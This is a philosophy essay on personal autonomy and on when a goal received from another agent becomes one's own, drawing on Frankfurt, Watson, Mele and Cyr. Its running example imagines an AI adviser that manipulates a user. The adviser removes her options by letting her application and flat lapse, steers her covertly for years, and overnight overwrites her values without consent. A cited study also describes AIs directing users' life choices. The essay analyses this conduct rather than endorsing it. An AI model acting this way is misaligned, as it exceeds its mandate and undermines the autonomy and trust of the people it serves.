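# Goals That Come from Others, and When They Are One's Own

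## What it means to receive a goal and to make it one's own

People get many of their goals from others. A child acquires a parent's religion, a student picks up a teacher's passion for beetles, and some people now ask an AI system what to do with their lives. Philosophers ask when such a goal counts as the person's own, and they mostly treat the question as part of the theory of autonomy. The word comes from the Greek for "self-governing" and originally described city states. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy*, it was not commonly applied to persons until the European Enlightenment. Immanuel Kant gave it a moral meaning, the capacity of a rational will to impose the moral law on itself. Most current work is about personal autonomy, which someone can have or lack in any area of life, such as work, faith or marriage.

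Whether a goal is someone's own matters in practice because autonomy is one of the standard reasons against paternalism. People who think a goal is really someone's own tend to think they should let her pursue it, even if they find it foolish. They are readier to step in if they think the goal is really another agent's.

### Autonomy, authenticity and ownership

Autonomy means governing oneself by motives and values that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) sorts its proposed conditions into two families. Competency conditions concern abilities such as reasoning and self-control. Authenticity conditions concern whether the motives and values belong to the person in the first place. Someone who longs to write a novel and never gets out of bed has a competency problem. A cult member who works sixteen hours a day for the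 leader may be extremely competent, and the doubt about him is a doubt about authenticity. (In everyday speech "authentic" also names a virtue, being true to oneself. The philosophical term is narrower.)

Autonomy also differs from freedom, which is mostly a matter of whether people can act on their desires. Autonomy concerns whether those desires are their own. It can be local, applying to only one part of a person's life. An addicted smoker may run her life well in general and still fail to govern herself about cigarettes. The local sense is the useful one for received goals.

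Ownership is harder to pin down, because every desire a person has is hers in the thin sense that nobody else is having it. The paper *Desires... and Beliefs... of One's Own* distinguishes desires that merely happen to be a person's own from those she would need in order to be autonomous. Owning a goal in the sense that matters for self-government means owning it in the second, stronger sense.

It is also distinct from the feeling of ownership. *Optimized but Unowned* (Chi, Rietsche and colleagues, 2026), a study of personal goals written by an AI, uses "psychological ownership" for the sense that a thing is "mine", which comes from controlling it, putting effort into it and knowing it closely. The paper distinguishes this from self-concordance, the degree to which a goal expresses someone's lasting interests and values, and notes that a goal can fit a person well and still feel imposed.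 Presumably the reverse can happen too, since a skilful enough manipulator would leave the victim with a goal that feels entirely their own.

### The marsh

Machines have taken over the paid work that Ines did for twenty years. She has enough to live on and no plan. Her next aim, to restore a drained marsh near her town, comes from an AI adviser she talks to most days. The adviser is the Proposer, meaning the agent from whom a goal comes, whether that agent suggests it, instils it or builds someone to have it. How Ines comes to have the goal varies from case to case, but she always ends up out early planting reeds, glad to be doing it, and ready to tell any friend who asks that she approves of the whole thing.

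- (a) The adviser offers the aim with reasons. Ines has asked what she might do. It describes the marsh, the floods that a restored marsh would soften, the years of mud and paperwork, and a few quite different projects. She argues with it, thinks for some weeks and chooses the marsh.
- (b) The aim wins because the adviser has removed the other options. Ines was considering a teaching course and a move to her sister's city. The adviser handles her correspondence, and it lets the application lapse and the flat go to someone else. The marsh is what remains, and she takes it.
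- (c) The aim grows through slow steering that she does not notice. For two years the adviser brings up herons when she is cheerful and dwells on the drawbacks of everything else. She believes the marsh was her idea.
- (d) The adviser implants the aim overnight. Ines has never cared about wetlands. While she sleeps, and without her consent, it replaces the values that would have stood in the way. Her memories are intact, and she wakes up wanting the marsh.
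- (e) Someone designed Ines to want it. Before her conception, a Proposer with extraordinary powers of prediction arranged her genes and circumstances so that at fifty she would take up the marsh. After that nobody interfered with her at all.

The list runs from least to most intrusive, measured by how much of Ines the Proposer determines. Later cases are not necessarily worse. In (e), for example, nobody overrides her judgment, because she does not yet exist when the Proposer acts.

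Variants (d) and (e) are science fiction, but the milder ones are close to things that already happen. Many of the online discussants studied in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) described using chatbots to think through life purpose and personal meaning. In a survey for *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of people who put personal questions to language models, 83% of participants said they gained new perspectives or possibilities, and 77% a plan for what to do next. That sounds like (a). *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of real conversations with AI systems, describes a less comfortable pattern. In one group of conversations, the AI repeatedly told users what they "should" and "must" do about careers, spending and dating, and users frequently adopted its commitments as their own standards without doing any moral reasoning themselves.

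### Four questions about one goal

A goal's origin is where it came from. In every variant on the list, Ines's goal came from a Proposer. So origin in this sense doesn't distinguish the variants, and anyone who feels a difference between (a) and (d) must be reacting to something else.

Uptake is how she came to hold the goal, including whether she assessed it, had anything to compare it with, and knew that someone was influencing her. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), an ethical framework for AI systems with human-like manners, treats stealthy influence as a problem of uptake. On this view, surface consent proves little, and we need to look at whether alternatives were genuinely available, whether the person's reasons were her own, and whether she could have disagreed. Variant (b) fails because alternatives were not genuinely available. Variant (c) is less clear, because Ines does have reasons,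 but the adviser has skewed her judgment each time she weighed them.

A person can acquire a goal freely and later no longer hold it freely. *Beyond History* (Weimer 2009) builds on an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful reflection to make herself a heroin addict so that she can study the experience. Later she becomes convinced that the experiment is too dangerous and judges it best to get rid of the desire, but by then she cannot. Although she acquired the desire autonomously, she no longer possesses it autonomously. Mele proposes that a person possesses a desire autonomously over some period only if, during that period, she is able to shed it or does not rationally judge it best to do so.

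Suppose that in (a), ten years on, Ines concludes that the rising sea has made the project hopeless but finds that she cannot stop. She took up the goal in an acceptable way, but the way she now holds it is defective. On the morning after the implant in (d), she is delighted with the marsh and sees no reason to give it up, so she satisfies Mele's condition even if she could never shake off the desire. The condition alone therefore does not identify whatever is wrong with (d). Weimer also thinks that full autonomy in some area of life requires the capacity to act on one's values there, though the action need not succeed. Ines's autonomy is therefore not threatened if the marsh keeps drying out.

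In Mele's *Manipulated Agents*, being morally responsible for an action is a matter of deserving moral credit or blame for it. Whether Ines is responsible for pursuing the marsh is a different question from whether the marsh is her own goal. If she gambled away the volunteers' money one weekend, against everything she values, she would plainly be to blame, though she would hardly be governing herself. John Martin Fischer (2010), in *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action*, uses weakness of will to argue that responsibility is necessary for autonomy but not sufficient. He can describe what autonomy adds only with a metaphor, being "guided internally".

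Others separate autonomy from moral responsibility more sharply. *The relationship between autonomous and morally responsible agency* argues that neither is necessary for the other, partly because an agent needs to know less to be autonomous than to be responsible. Radoilska (2022), in *Autonomy and Responsibility*, thinks the separation has gone too far, since each concept has several versions, and versions of one pair with versions of the other. Authenticity pairs with attributability. An act or trait is attributable to a person when it expresses her deep self, so that admiration or disdain for her is fitting. This pairing seems right for ownership. Whether Ines's devotion to the marsh is her own is close to the question of whether it tells us who she is, and much further from whether anyone may hold her accountable.

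### Why the manipulation literature is about blame

Most of the philosophical cases that resemble (d) and (e) come from a dispute about free will. Compatibilists hold that people can be free and responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do, and incompatibilists deny it. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) sets out the argument that made manipulation famous in this dispute. Its first premise is that someone who has been manipulated into an action, say by brain surgery, is not responsible for it. Its second premise is that this victim does not differ from an ordinary person in a deterministic world in any way that bears on responsibility. The argument concludes that ordinary people in such a world are not responsible either, and that compatibilism is therefore false.

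An argument of this kind needs a victim who seems blameless and meets every compatibilist condition, which is why the examples feature neuroscientists and goddesses and the best-known victims commit murder. De Marco and Cyr distinguish mid-life manipulation, which intervenes on an existing adult, from original-design manipulation, which happens entirely before the victim is born. Variants (d) and (e) follow this distinction.

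The kinds of influence in (b) and (c) are studied in a separate literature on guilt trips, advertising, nudges and medical consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) calls these ordinary manipulation, as opposed to the "global" kind that reprograms most of a person's mind, and names only two authors who have explored the connections between the two kinds. One influential account defines ordinary manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits (c) well but fits nagging and peer pressure badly, because the target is almost certain to notice them.

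Arpaly, in *Responsibility, Applied Ethics, and Complex Autonomy Theories*, warns that we cannot simply assume that a theory of autonomy has consequences for responsibility. The same caution applies in reverse, so we cannot simply infer that a desire was not someone's own because she is not to blame for acting on it. The cases in the literature on blame are still useful for thinking about ownership, perhaps more useful than they are for thinking about blame. De Marco and Cyr report Fischer's proposal that our intuitions about manipulated agents are responses to their loss of autonomy. Fischer thinks responsibility does not require autonomy, so if he is right, intuitions that philosophers have treated as evidence about blame are evidence about ownership. Many philosophers would dispute this, but the implant in (d) is still disturbing even though Ines has hurt no one.

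### What might make the marsh hers

The main theories disagree about what makes a goal one's own. On an endorsement view, such as Harry Frankfurt's, the marsh is Ines's own goal if she wants to be moved by her desire for it. Historical theories add that ownership depends partly on how she came by the desire, so it can be undermined by bypassing, which means giving her a value in a way that skips her capacity to assess it. Relational theories consider her dealings with other people, including whether these have left her with enough self-respect and self-trust to form a view of her own. Other theories consider whether she responds to good reasons, for instance whether she would drop the marsh on learning that it would flood the school. Sceptics hold that no goal is anyone's own in the required sense, because causes outside people's control fix all their motives, and that the adviser in (d)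 merely makes this easy to see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) stresses that theorists can and often do combine several of these conditions.

Most of this debate would be unnecessary if the origin of a goal never mattered. Frankfurt came close to saying so. He held that if a person is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it is well integrated with the rest of his psychology, then for judging his responsibility "it makes no difference" how he came to have it. Mele (2025) quotes this passage in *Moral Responsibility* in order to oppose it. Elsewhere Frankfurt said much the same about how autonomous a choice is. Variant (d) is a problem for this view. If we stipulate that Ines after the implant has all the same present attitudes and abilities as Ines in (a), and nothing in the past counts, then her goal for the marsh is equally her own in both cases, which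 many people cannot believe.

A defender might look for some present defect in the implanted Ines, such as an inability to question her new value. Weimer answers that the manipulator need not damage that ability. He can place the value so near the centre of her identity that she judges other things by it and seldom questions it. The better defence is probably to accept that the value is her own and point to similar cases in real life. Some religious converts and new parents report radical changes that they neither foresaw nor controlled, and few of us tell them that their love for God or the baby is not their own.

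Case (a) counts against the opposite shortcut, the view that origin always matters and a goal that began with another agent is to that extent not one's own. Ines heard reasons, argued, had other projects to choose from and took her time, and it is hard to see what more she could have done if the idea had been hers from the start. The view would also imply that almost nothing anyone wants is fully their own. Copp, in *Autonomy and the Social Construction of Values*, argues that without the influence of culture, family and friends we might have had no values at all, and that a child's not choosing her values does not undermine her autonomy. Any plausible account of basic autonomy has to count most adults as having it. Someone who insists that a borrowed goal can never be one's own therefore agrees with the sceptic, perhaps without meaning to.

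Variant (a) can still involve manipulation, though, because the adviser knows a great deal about Ines and chose which facts to mention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation raises the worry that nudges that merely inform can manipulate by selecting which accurate information to give. If the adviser left out the farm that the new marsh would cover because it predicted that mentioning the farm would make Ines say no, (a) is somewhat closer to (c).

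## Endorsement as the test, and endorsement that has been engineered

In every variant of the marsh story, Ines approves of her goal, and on hierarchical theories her approval is what makes the goal her own. These theories hold that a desire is someone's own when a higher-order attitude backs it. A higher-order attitude is a desire or judgment about one of her own desires. Endorsement is a person's approval, on reflection, of one of her own desires or goals. Harry Frankfurt founded this family of theories in 1971 with "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (reprinted in Watson 1982, *Free Will*). His subject was free will, but he also wanted to explain how some of a person's desires can be more truly hers than others, and philosophers of autonomy adopted his explanation.

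### Desires about desires

A first-order desire, in Frankfurt's terms, is a desire to do something or not to do it. It can be weak, unconscious or at odds with other desires. A person's will, as he uses the word, is the desire that moves her to act, or would move her if she acted.

A second-order desire is a desire to have some desire. Frankfurt's example is a doctor who treats addicts and would like to know how their craving feels. The doctor wants to want the drug but doesn't want to take it, and he may even make sure that he can't. By contrast, a man might want his desire to concentrate on his work to govern what he does. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition, which is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will.

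A wanton is a creature with no second-order volitions. Frankfurt counts all nonhuman animals and very young children as wantons, and perhaps some adults. A wanton can be clever and can deliberate at length about how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

Frankfurt then compares three drug addicts, none of whom can resist the craving. The unwilling addict wants both to take the drug and to abstain, and has a second-order volition in favor of abstaining. By taking sides he makes the desire to abstain more truly his own, so he can sensibly complain that a force other than his own drives him to the drug. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one wins. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to renew the craving if it faded. His will isn't free in Frankfurt's strict sense, since he would take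 the drug whatever he wanted his will to be. But Frankfurt thinks that he takes it freely, and may be morally responsible for taking it, since the craving moves him partly because he wants it to.

Suppose the adviser in (d) had been clumsier and had implanted only an urge. Ines wakes up with an overpowering wish to plant reeds. She thinks it ridiculous and sits down to fill in her pension forms, but by ten she has given in and put on her waders. Frankfurt can explain what is wrong here. Like his unwilling addict, Ines is moved by a desire she does not want to act on, so the urge is hers only in the thin sense.

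### What gives the higher desire its authority

Watson's own essay in the same anthology, "Free Agency", contains the best-known objection to all this, which has roughly these steps.

1. A desire is a person's own in the strong sense only if she has a higher-order desire that backs it.
2. A higher-order desire is one more desire, and being about another desire does not by itself make it any more hers.
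3. So it can make a lower desire hers only if it is already hers in the strong sense.
4. But then she needs a still higher desire to back that one, and so on without end.

As Watson puts it, someone could be a wanton about her second-order desires. Adding them to an inner conflict just increases the number of competing desires.

Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He replied that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving her no further question to ask. Watson found this reply either lame or self-defeating. He argued that refusing to appeal to yet higher orders is arbitrary unless something gives the refusal authority. If decisive commitment gives it that authority, the hierarchy of desires is unnecessary, because a person can commit herself directly to a course of action.

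The charge of arbitrariness is the easier one to answer. In a later essay, "Identification and Wholeheartedness", Frankfurt compared the decisive person to someone who adds up a column of figures, checks the sum and stops. Her stopping is not arbitrary, because she has no reason to expect a different result from checking again. Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* traces Frankfurt's move from this idea to the notions of wholeheartedness and satisfaction. A person is wholehearted about a desire when she is undivided in standing behind it, and satisfied with it when she has no interest in changing it. Satisfaction ends the regress because it is the absence of a certain restlessness and so needs no further attitude to back it. In his Tanner lectures, Frankfurt (2005) also gives a central place to love, which he thinks gives people decisive motives and strictly limits what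 they can will.

Peeters doubts that these additions succeed. One difficulty is that a person can lack any interest in changing because she is worn out. Killmister reports in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that Michael Bratman and David Velleman both made this objection to the original theory, arguing that a second-order volition that comes from depression or ennui does not represent the person's own standpoint. They proposed asking whether she treats the desire as a reason for acting.

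Watson replaces Frankfurt's higher-order desires with values. He took from Plato the idea that judging something good is a source of motivation, separate from appetite and passion. A mother may feel a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a losing squash player may want to smash his opponent's face with the racquet, though neither sees anything to be said for doing it. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, when calm and not deceiving herself, as defining a good and defensible life. She acts unfreely when another motive moves her to act against those values. He notes that upbringing can give people motives that are not values. For example, someone may recoil from divorce because her family taught her to, while seeing no justification for staying married.

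Watson thinks values can do what higher-order desires can't because a person can reject some of her values only by relying on others. If she set them all aside at once, she would have no point of view left to judge them from. His account is also closer to how people decide. Ines asks whether the marsh is worth restoring, and seldom asks whether she wants her feelings about marshes to move her to act.

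Eleonore Stump combined the two approaches. In the revised theory of *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will* (1988), a second-order volition must come from the person's own reasoning, however hasty or confused, that acting on the desire would be good. Higher orders then mostly add nothing, because asking whether one wants to want to want the marsh means going over the case for the marsh again. Stump allows an exception for desires that lag behind a change of mind, as with a lapsed Baptist at a sailing club who drinks beer, feels guilty, and wishes he didn't still want to be the sort of man who refuses it. This seems the best answer to the regress, but it makes the authority come from reasoning rather than from the hierarchy.

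### Owning what one does not approve of

Irving Thalberg asked why anyone should identify a person with her higher-order attitudes, when psychologists since Freud have taught us that our darker and less rational desires may be at least as important. Stump answers with a variation on the biblical story of Tamar, whose half-brother raped her. In Stump's version, Tamar bears a son who grows up to look just like his father, and one day she hits him. She may think that she loves the boy and lost control, or she may decide that, sadly, she hates him. She feels the same revulsion in both cases. The revulsion belongs to the unrepentant Tamar, who decides she hates him, because she assents to it, and that assent is a second-order volition after all.

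Killmister's cases are harder to accommodate, because in them people assent to attitudes they don't approve of. Someone is afraid of flying, though she knows that planes are safer than the car she drives every day. She regards the fear as unreasonable but also as part of who she is, so she lets it determine where she goes on holiday. Killmister calls this "authentic alienation" and names the type after the neurotic characters Woody Allen plays in his films. On Frankfurt's original theory her autonomy is intact, since she wants her fear to move her. The same is true on Bratman's and Velleman's theories, since she takes the fear to be a reason. A theory that tests only for alienation from the fear would count her as lacking autonomy, and that seems wrong too.

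Killmister concludes that a person can endorse an attitude in two ways. She can find it reasonable by whatever standard she applies to it, such as whether fear is fitting or envy is decent, and she can accept it as a reason for action. She can do either without the other, but she governs herself more fully when she does both. An addict who finds the drug desirable but thinks her health matters more therefore governs herself more fully than a "doubly unwilling" addict, who rejects both the craving and the idea that it gives her a reason to act.

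Killmister still thinks approval contributes to autonomy, but the cases may support a stronger conclusion about ownership. Suppose Ines thinks her tenderness for herons is foolish and out of proportion to anything about them, but she goes to the marsh because she has always been a sentimental fool and wouldn't know herself otherwise. It would be odd to say that this goal is less her own than a sensible pastime she would approve of without reservation. *In Defense of Ambivalence*, by Feldman and Hazlett, offers some indirect support, arguing against Frankfurt's ideal of wholeheartedness with cases in which being torn contributes to a person's wellbeing. A goal can probably be one's own without full approval, though some acceptance of it may be necessary.

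### Installing the approval along with the goal

Whether endorsement is sufficient is a separate matter, and here the trouble comes from manipulators.

1. On a purely structural theory such as Frankfurt's, whether a goal is someone's own depends only on how her attitudes fit together now.
2. A skilled enough manipulator could produce any such fit overnight, including approval and complete satisfaction.
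3. A goal that someone acquires in this way, together with her approval of it, is not thereby her own.
4. So the right fit among present attitudes is not enough.

This objection stands even if the regress is fully answered, because a manipulator can supply whatever ends the hierarchy. McKenna (2012) points out that the manipulation arguments against compatibilism all build on cases of this kind. Watson asks whether the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* might have effective second-order volitions. The point counts equally against his own theory, as he admits in a footnote, since a manipulator who can install desires can presumably install values too.

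Stump denies that anyone can install a second-order volition in another person, and she uses two characters from Dostoevsky as her example. If Verkhovensky fed thoughts into Stavrogin's mind continuously, Stavrogin would be a puppet and no longer a person. If he did it only now and then, Stavrogin's own intellect would still have to accept or reject each thought, and any resulting volition would be Stavrogin's. That may be right about planted conclusions, but it is much less convincing about planted starting points. The adviser in (d) need not plant the thought that Ines should restore the marsh. It changes what she cares about, and in the morning her own intellect reasons from those new concerns, without further help, to the conclusion that she should restore it.

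Gerald Dworkin, another early hierarchical theorist, added the missing condition to the definition of autonomy. An autonomous person must identify with her motives, and her identification must have what he called procedural independence, which it lacks if it results from things like manipulation, deception or hypnotic suggestion. He did not require independence in the content of her choices. A monk who has thought it over and wants to live under orders can be autonomous, and so could Ines if she knowingly decided to let the adviser plan her days. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, reaches a similar view. Because higher-order desires may themselves be products of indoctrination, Hyun requires that a person's values have a causal history free of coercion, manipulation and constraint.

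Procedural independence gives the verdict most people want about (c) and (d), but doesn't explain it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal autonomy objects that accounts which merely stipulate that some influences pervert a person's reasoning leave it mysterious why those influences do so and others don't. Schooling and falling in love also shape what people approve of. Until someone says what hypnosis does that good teaching doesn't, the condition only lists suspect influences. A theory that includes this condition is also no longer purely structural.

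### "Circumstances over which we have no control"

Frankfurt refused to add any such condition. In the 1971 essay he says it is coherent for another agency to be responsible for someone's having free will. In a footnote he imagines that a third party deliberately addicted the willing addict. He says the addict and the third party may then both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug, just as two people who flick two switches for the same lamp at the same moment are each fully responsible for the light. He goes further in a 2002 reply to John Martin Fischer, which Cyr's *Carving a Life from Legacy* (2018) quotes at length. There he says that even if a manipulator gives a person an entirely new character, she is responsible for the choices that flow from it. All of us are shaped "by circumstances over which we have no control", and Frankfurt considers it irrelevant whether these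 are natural forces or another agent's designs.

A passage in *Toward Post-Cartesian Theology, Part 4* (2007), a blog essay on his work, gives the positive side of the view. People become responsible for their characters by taking responsibility for them, which a person does when he identifies with some of his attitudes, "whether or not it was he that caused himself to have them".

The lamp example helps more than it may seem to. Much of the horror people feel in (d) is at what the adviser did, and calling the marsh Ines's own goal doesn't excuse that, just as a stolen coat is still stolen even if it fits the person who receives it. But people also feel that something is now wrong with Ines's relation to the marsh, and Frankfurt needs an argument that this feeling is mistaken.

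Cyr argues that if people ever act freely, each of them has a first free act. A person cannot have freely shaped the character behind that act, because the shaping would have been an earlier free act. So it must be possible to act freely from a character one did not choose. It follows that we can't call a manipulated adult unfree just because she had no say in what she is like. Cyr's example, taken from Mele, is a kind woman who wakes with a cruel man's values. Cyr also argues that anyone who demands more control than this demands control over one's character at every earlier time, which nobody who began to exist could have.

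This argument shows that lack of control over one's character can't by itself make an implanted goal alien, or every child's first goals would be alien too. But other things may still be wrong with the implant. A young child has no settled values for her parents to overwrite, whereas Ines had fifty years' worth, and the adviser removed the ones in its way. Cyr partly concedes this by saying that freedom comes in degrees, like a tennis player's control over her serve, and that manipulated agents have less of it because they have less control over their own constitution. Frankfurt had called how someone came to be as she is irrelevant, but if Cyr is right, it matters at least to how free she is.

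### A man with sliders

Cyr draws the argument from Greg Egan's short story "Reasons to Be Cheerful". Mark, the narrator, has a brain tumour at twelve that floods him with happiness. The treatment saves him but leaves him with neurological damage, and for nearly two decades he feels only dread and sadness. Dr Durrani then fills the damaged region with a polymer foam that works as a neural network, built from the brain records of about 4,000 dead men. Mark has every connection that any of them had. He wakes up enjoying everything. He rates all music at least 18 out of 20 and finds everyone he meets stunningly beautiful.

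Mark likes everything equally and so has no tastes, so Durrani installs software that lets him adjust his likings with imaginary sliders. He sets himself to crave fruit over junk food, for his health. Later he wants to love one person more than the rest. He switches off his interest in everyone for a week and switches it back on when a woman named Julia walks into the bookshop where he works. He falls in love with her. When he tells her how it happened, she is forgiving, but by the next day she has decided she can't continue a relationship with 4,000 dead men. Mark could turn down his grief and chooses not to. At the end he looks at his father and reflects that his parents and ten million ancestors are in his head anyway, so 4,000 more make little difference.

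Mark does remarkably well on Frankfurt's theory because his desires change on command to match the desires he wants to have, while most people can only hope theirs will. Cyr concludes that Mark chooses Julia freely even though the material for his choice came from others, and that ordinary people are in the same position because their material came from evolution and their parents.

The story is persuasive about that, but Mark is a poor stand-in for Ines in (d), and Cyr himself says this isn't strictly a case of manipulation. Mark agreed to the operation, which gave him tastes where he had almost none. The dead donors have no plans for him, and Durrani gives him the controls. The regress is the more serious threat to him, since he needs some preference to set the sliders, and he suspects that his wish to single anyone out came from the donors too. If anything saves him, it is that he has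 beliefs, memories and practical reasons to work with, and that he keeps revising the result.

If Ines had the same sliders on the morning after the implant, she would leave them where they are, because the adviser also made her approve of wanting the marsh. Control over one's desires gives little protection against a Proposer who has also chosen what one will use that control for.

### The marsh, with the approval installed

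A defender of Frankfurt can still argue that the goal could become Ines's own. In the 1971 essay, a person exercises free will by securing the agreement between her will and her second-order volitions, and lacks it if the agreement is only "a happy chance". On the first morning, Ines's desire and her approval arrive together, and neither has produced the other. By March this may have changed. It is raining, the volunteers have stopped coming, and she would much rather stay in bed, but she gets up because she wants to be someone who sees this through. Her approval now sustains the desire, much as the willing addict would revive a fading craving. On this reading, the goal becomes hers through what she does with it, and she takes responsibility for it in the way Frankfurt describes.

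Suppose a friend tells Ines what happened that night. Killmister holds that endorsement is fully secure only if it would survive fuller knowledge, with the person's own standards determining how much knowledge and what kind. If Ines is appalled and puts down her spade, her approval depended on ignorance, and an endorsement theorist can say that the goal was never securely her own. But a thorough adviser would have foreseen that she might find out, and would have given her standards by which the change did her a favour. Ines then feels sorry for her former self, who had no interest in wetlands, and goes back to her reeds. Her present attitudes won't distinguish her from someone who came to love the marsh by thinking about it. The difference lies in the values she had the evening before and how she lost them.

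## Implanted values and the view that history matters

Historical theorists think the trouble with (d) comes from what happened to Ines that night. Their main evidence is a set of paired stories by Alfred Mele, in which two people are internally alike and differ only in their pasts.

### Ann and Beth, Chuck and Sally

The older pair goes back to Mele's book *Autonomous Agents* (1995). Cyr retells a later version in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost all of it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but values many things above philosophy. Beth has thought about those values for years and is sure that long days in the office would ruin what is good in her life. Their dean wants her to be more like Ann. Without telling either woman, he hires psychologists to find out what motivates Ann, and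 then brainwashers who give Beth the same hierarchy of values and erase whatever competes with it. Beth now stays at the office into the evening to review a manuscript for a journal.

Most people feel that Ann's devotion to philosophy is her own and Beth's is not. The argument from there to history is short.

1. After the brainwashing, Beth has Ann's values, approves of them as Ann does and has the same abilities.
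2. If present attitudes and abilities settled whether a value is one's own, then Beth's devotion would be her own if Ann's is.
3. Ann's devotion is her own and Beth's is not.
4. So something else matters too, and the story leaves only the way each woman came by her values.

Mele calls this conclusion externalism and its denial internalism. He defines a person's internal condition as all the psychological truths about her at a given time that don't specify how she came to be that way. He claims only that people are sometimes responsible for an action partly because of how they came to be in the internal condition that produced it, so one convincing pair of cases is enough to establish externalism.

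The second pair comes from his *Manipulated Agents* (2019). Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he tortured animals but had reservations about it, so he set out to become wholehearted in his cruelty, and succeeded. Today he stalked and killed a homeless man called Don. Sally, whose story Cyr quotes at length in *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents*, came to see herself as petty and somewhat cruel when she was a teenager, and worked hard to change. She is now one of the kindest people on Earth, and seriously hurting anyone is not an option for her. One night, while she sleeps, psychologists erase the values that compete with Chuck's and implant his, leaving her memory intact. She wakes up wanting to kill George, a neighbour she has always found unpleasant. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds that it fits her values perfectly. She sees no good reason to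 hold back as long as she can get away with it, and kills him that afternoon. When she falls asleep, the psychologists reverse the changes.

Mele also reverses the story. As De Marco and Cyr report it, the manipulators give Chuck Sally's values, and he spends the day on charitable deeds that would have been unthinkable to him before. Many people think he deserves no credit. So the reaction to Sally isn't just leniency towards a nice woman.

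Beth is probably the better case for the question of ownership. Nobody is hurt and there is nothing to blame her for, so anyone who still feels that something is off must be reacting to her relation to philosophy itself.

### Which step to deny

Anyone who, like Frankfurt, thinks that only endorsement matters and origins are irrelevant has to reject some part of this argument. Sally and Chuck are not perfect twins, since Sally remembers being kind and Chuck has no such memories, but this is a weak reason to reject step 1. If the psychologists had also replaced Sally's memories, few people would think she had a better claim to her new values.

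That leaves the second half of step 3, and some philosophers reject the parallel claim about responsibility. Cyr quotes Manuel Vargas, whose intuition is that a Beth who has evil values for a single day is responsible for the evil she does that day. David Brink imagines a woman, Fig, whose psychosis gives her paranoid delusions about Professor Plum but leaves her too incompetent to act on them. Manipulation that bypasses her agency makes her responsive to reasons, and she then kills Plum. Brink thinks she has no more excuse than someone who was always responsive to reasons and killed out of dislike. He may be right about Fig, but she gained an ability, whereas Beth's case bothers people because she lost a way of life she had worked out for herself.

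Michael McKenna offers defenders of endorsement a gentler option. He argues that manipulated people are as responsible as anyone else for what they then do, but are responsible for fewer things, because they aren't responsible for their characters. Applied to ownership, this would mean that philosophy is now Beth's own goal, although she can't take credit for being a person who has it. This position is coherent, but it requires accepting that the dean succeeded in giving Beth a goal of her own, which historical theorists deny.

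### Mele's four clauses

Mele has turned cases like Sally's into a general condition. In his 2025 paper he quotes it from *Manipulated Agents*. A person does not do something freely, and is not morally responsible for doing it, if all of the following are true:

1. For years, until manipulators got their hands on him, his values ruled out his acquiring even a desire to do that kind of thing, let alone an intention.
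2. He was morally responsible for having those long-standing values.
3. Very recent manipulation, to which he did not consent and for which he is not responsible, suddenly and radically transformed his values and so made the action attractive to him.
4. The transformation ensures one of two things. Either (a) he can still intentionally do otherwise, but the only values that contribute to this ability are products of the manipulation and radically unlike any that it erased, or (b) his new values leave him unable to do otherwise, in the way that Martin Luther supposedly could do nothing but protest.

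Sally meets all four clauses. She had made herself into someone for whom murder was not an option. The psychologists changed her overnight without asking her. Anything that might still hold her back, such as a concern about getting caught, presumably came from Chuck along with her other new values.

Ines after the implant in (d) fits the condition less well. She never cared about wetlands, and some of her old values stood in the way of the marsh. But in (a) she comes to want the marsh after a few weeks of argument, so her old values can hardly have ruled out the desire itself, and clause 1 fails. For the condition to cover her, we have to change the story. Suppose her family drained that land, she has defended the dykes at every public meeting since she was thirty, and she could no more want to flood it than Sally could want to kill George. The implant then plainly meets the first three clauses,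 and also the fourth if the adviser was thorough.

The condition does not apply to (c), because two years of remarks about herons are neither sudden nor radical. This doesn't clear the adviser, since Mele describes one way to lose responsibility and leaves room for others. But it means the condition doesn't help us assess the kind of influence people are most likely to meet.

### Bypassing

Dworkin's procedural independence left open how hypnosis differs from good teaching. The usual answer is that hypnosis bypasses a person's capacity to assess a value, while a teacher gives the student something to assess. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, describe a family of views built on this idea. On these views, Sally isn't responsible partly because her new attitudes bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life, such as the capacities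 to assess a value critically, endorse it and sustain it. This explanation doesn't require a manipulator. If a strange electromagnetic storm had changed a woman as the psychologists changed Sally, it would have bypassed the same capacities.

Bypassing someone's judgment can't be enough to remove responsibility, though, because it happens all the time. Mele imagines Carl, who has sworn off snacks for six months. He feels a medium-strength urge to snack a couple of times a day and gives in on about one day in ten. One day a manipulator flashes a subliminal message that gives him an urge of the same strength, and he eats the snack. The urge bypassed his judgment entirely, but if he is responsible for the other snacks, he is surely responsible for this one.

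So in 1995 Mele required more than bypassing for compulsion. On his account, as Weimer describes it, a person is compelled to have a value if she acquired it through bypassing and, as a result, is practically unable to shed it. "Practically unable" means that she can't voluntarily produce the conditions under which she could shed the value, and that those conditions won't arise in any other way. Mele makes two exceptions. Bypassing doesn't count if the person arranged it, as when someone pays a hypnotist to make her hate cigarettes. It also doesn't count if she has, or once had, other attitudes that would support her identifying with the value, provided that those attitudes aren't themselves unsheddable products of bypassing she didn't arrange.

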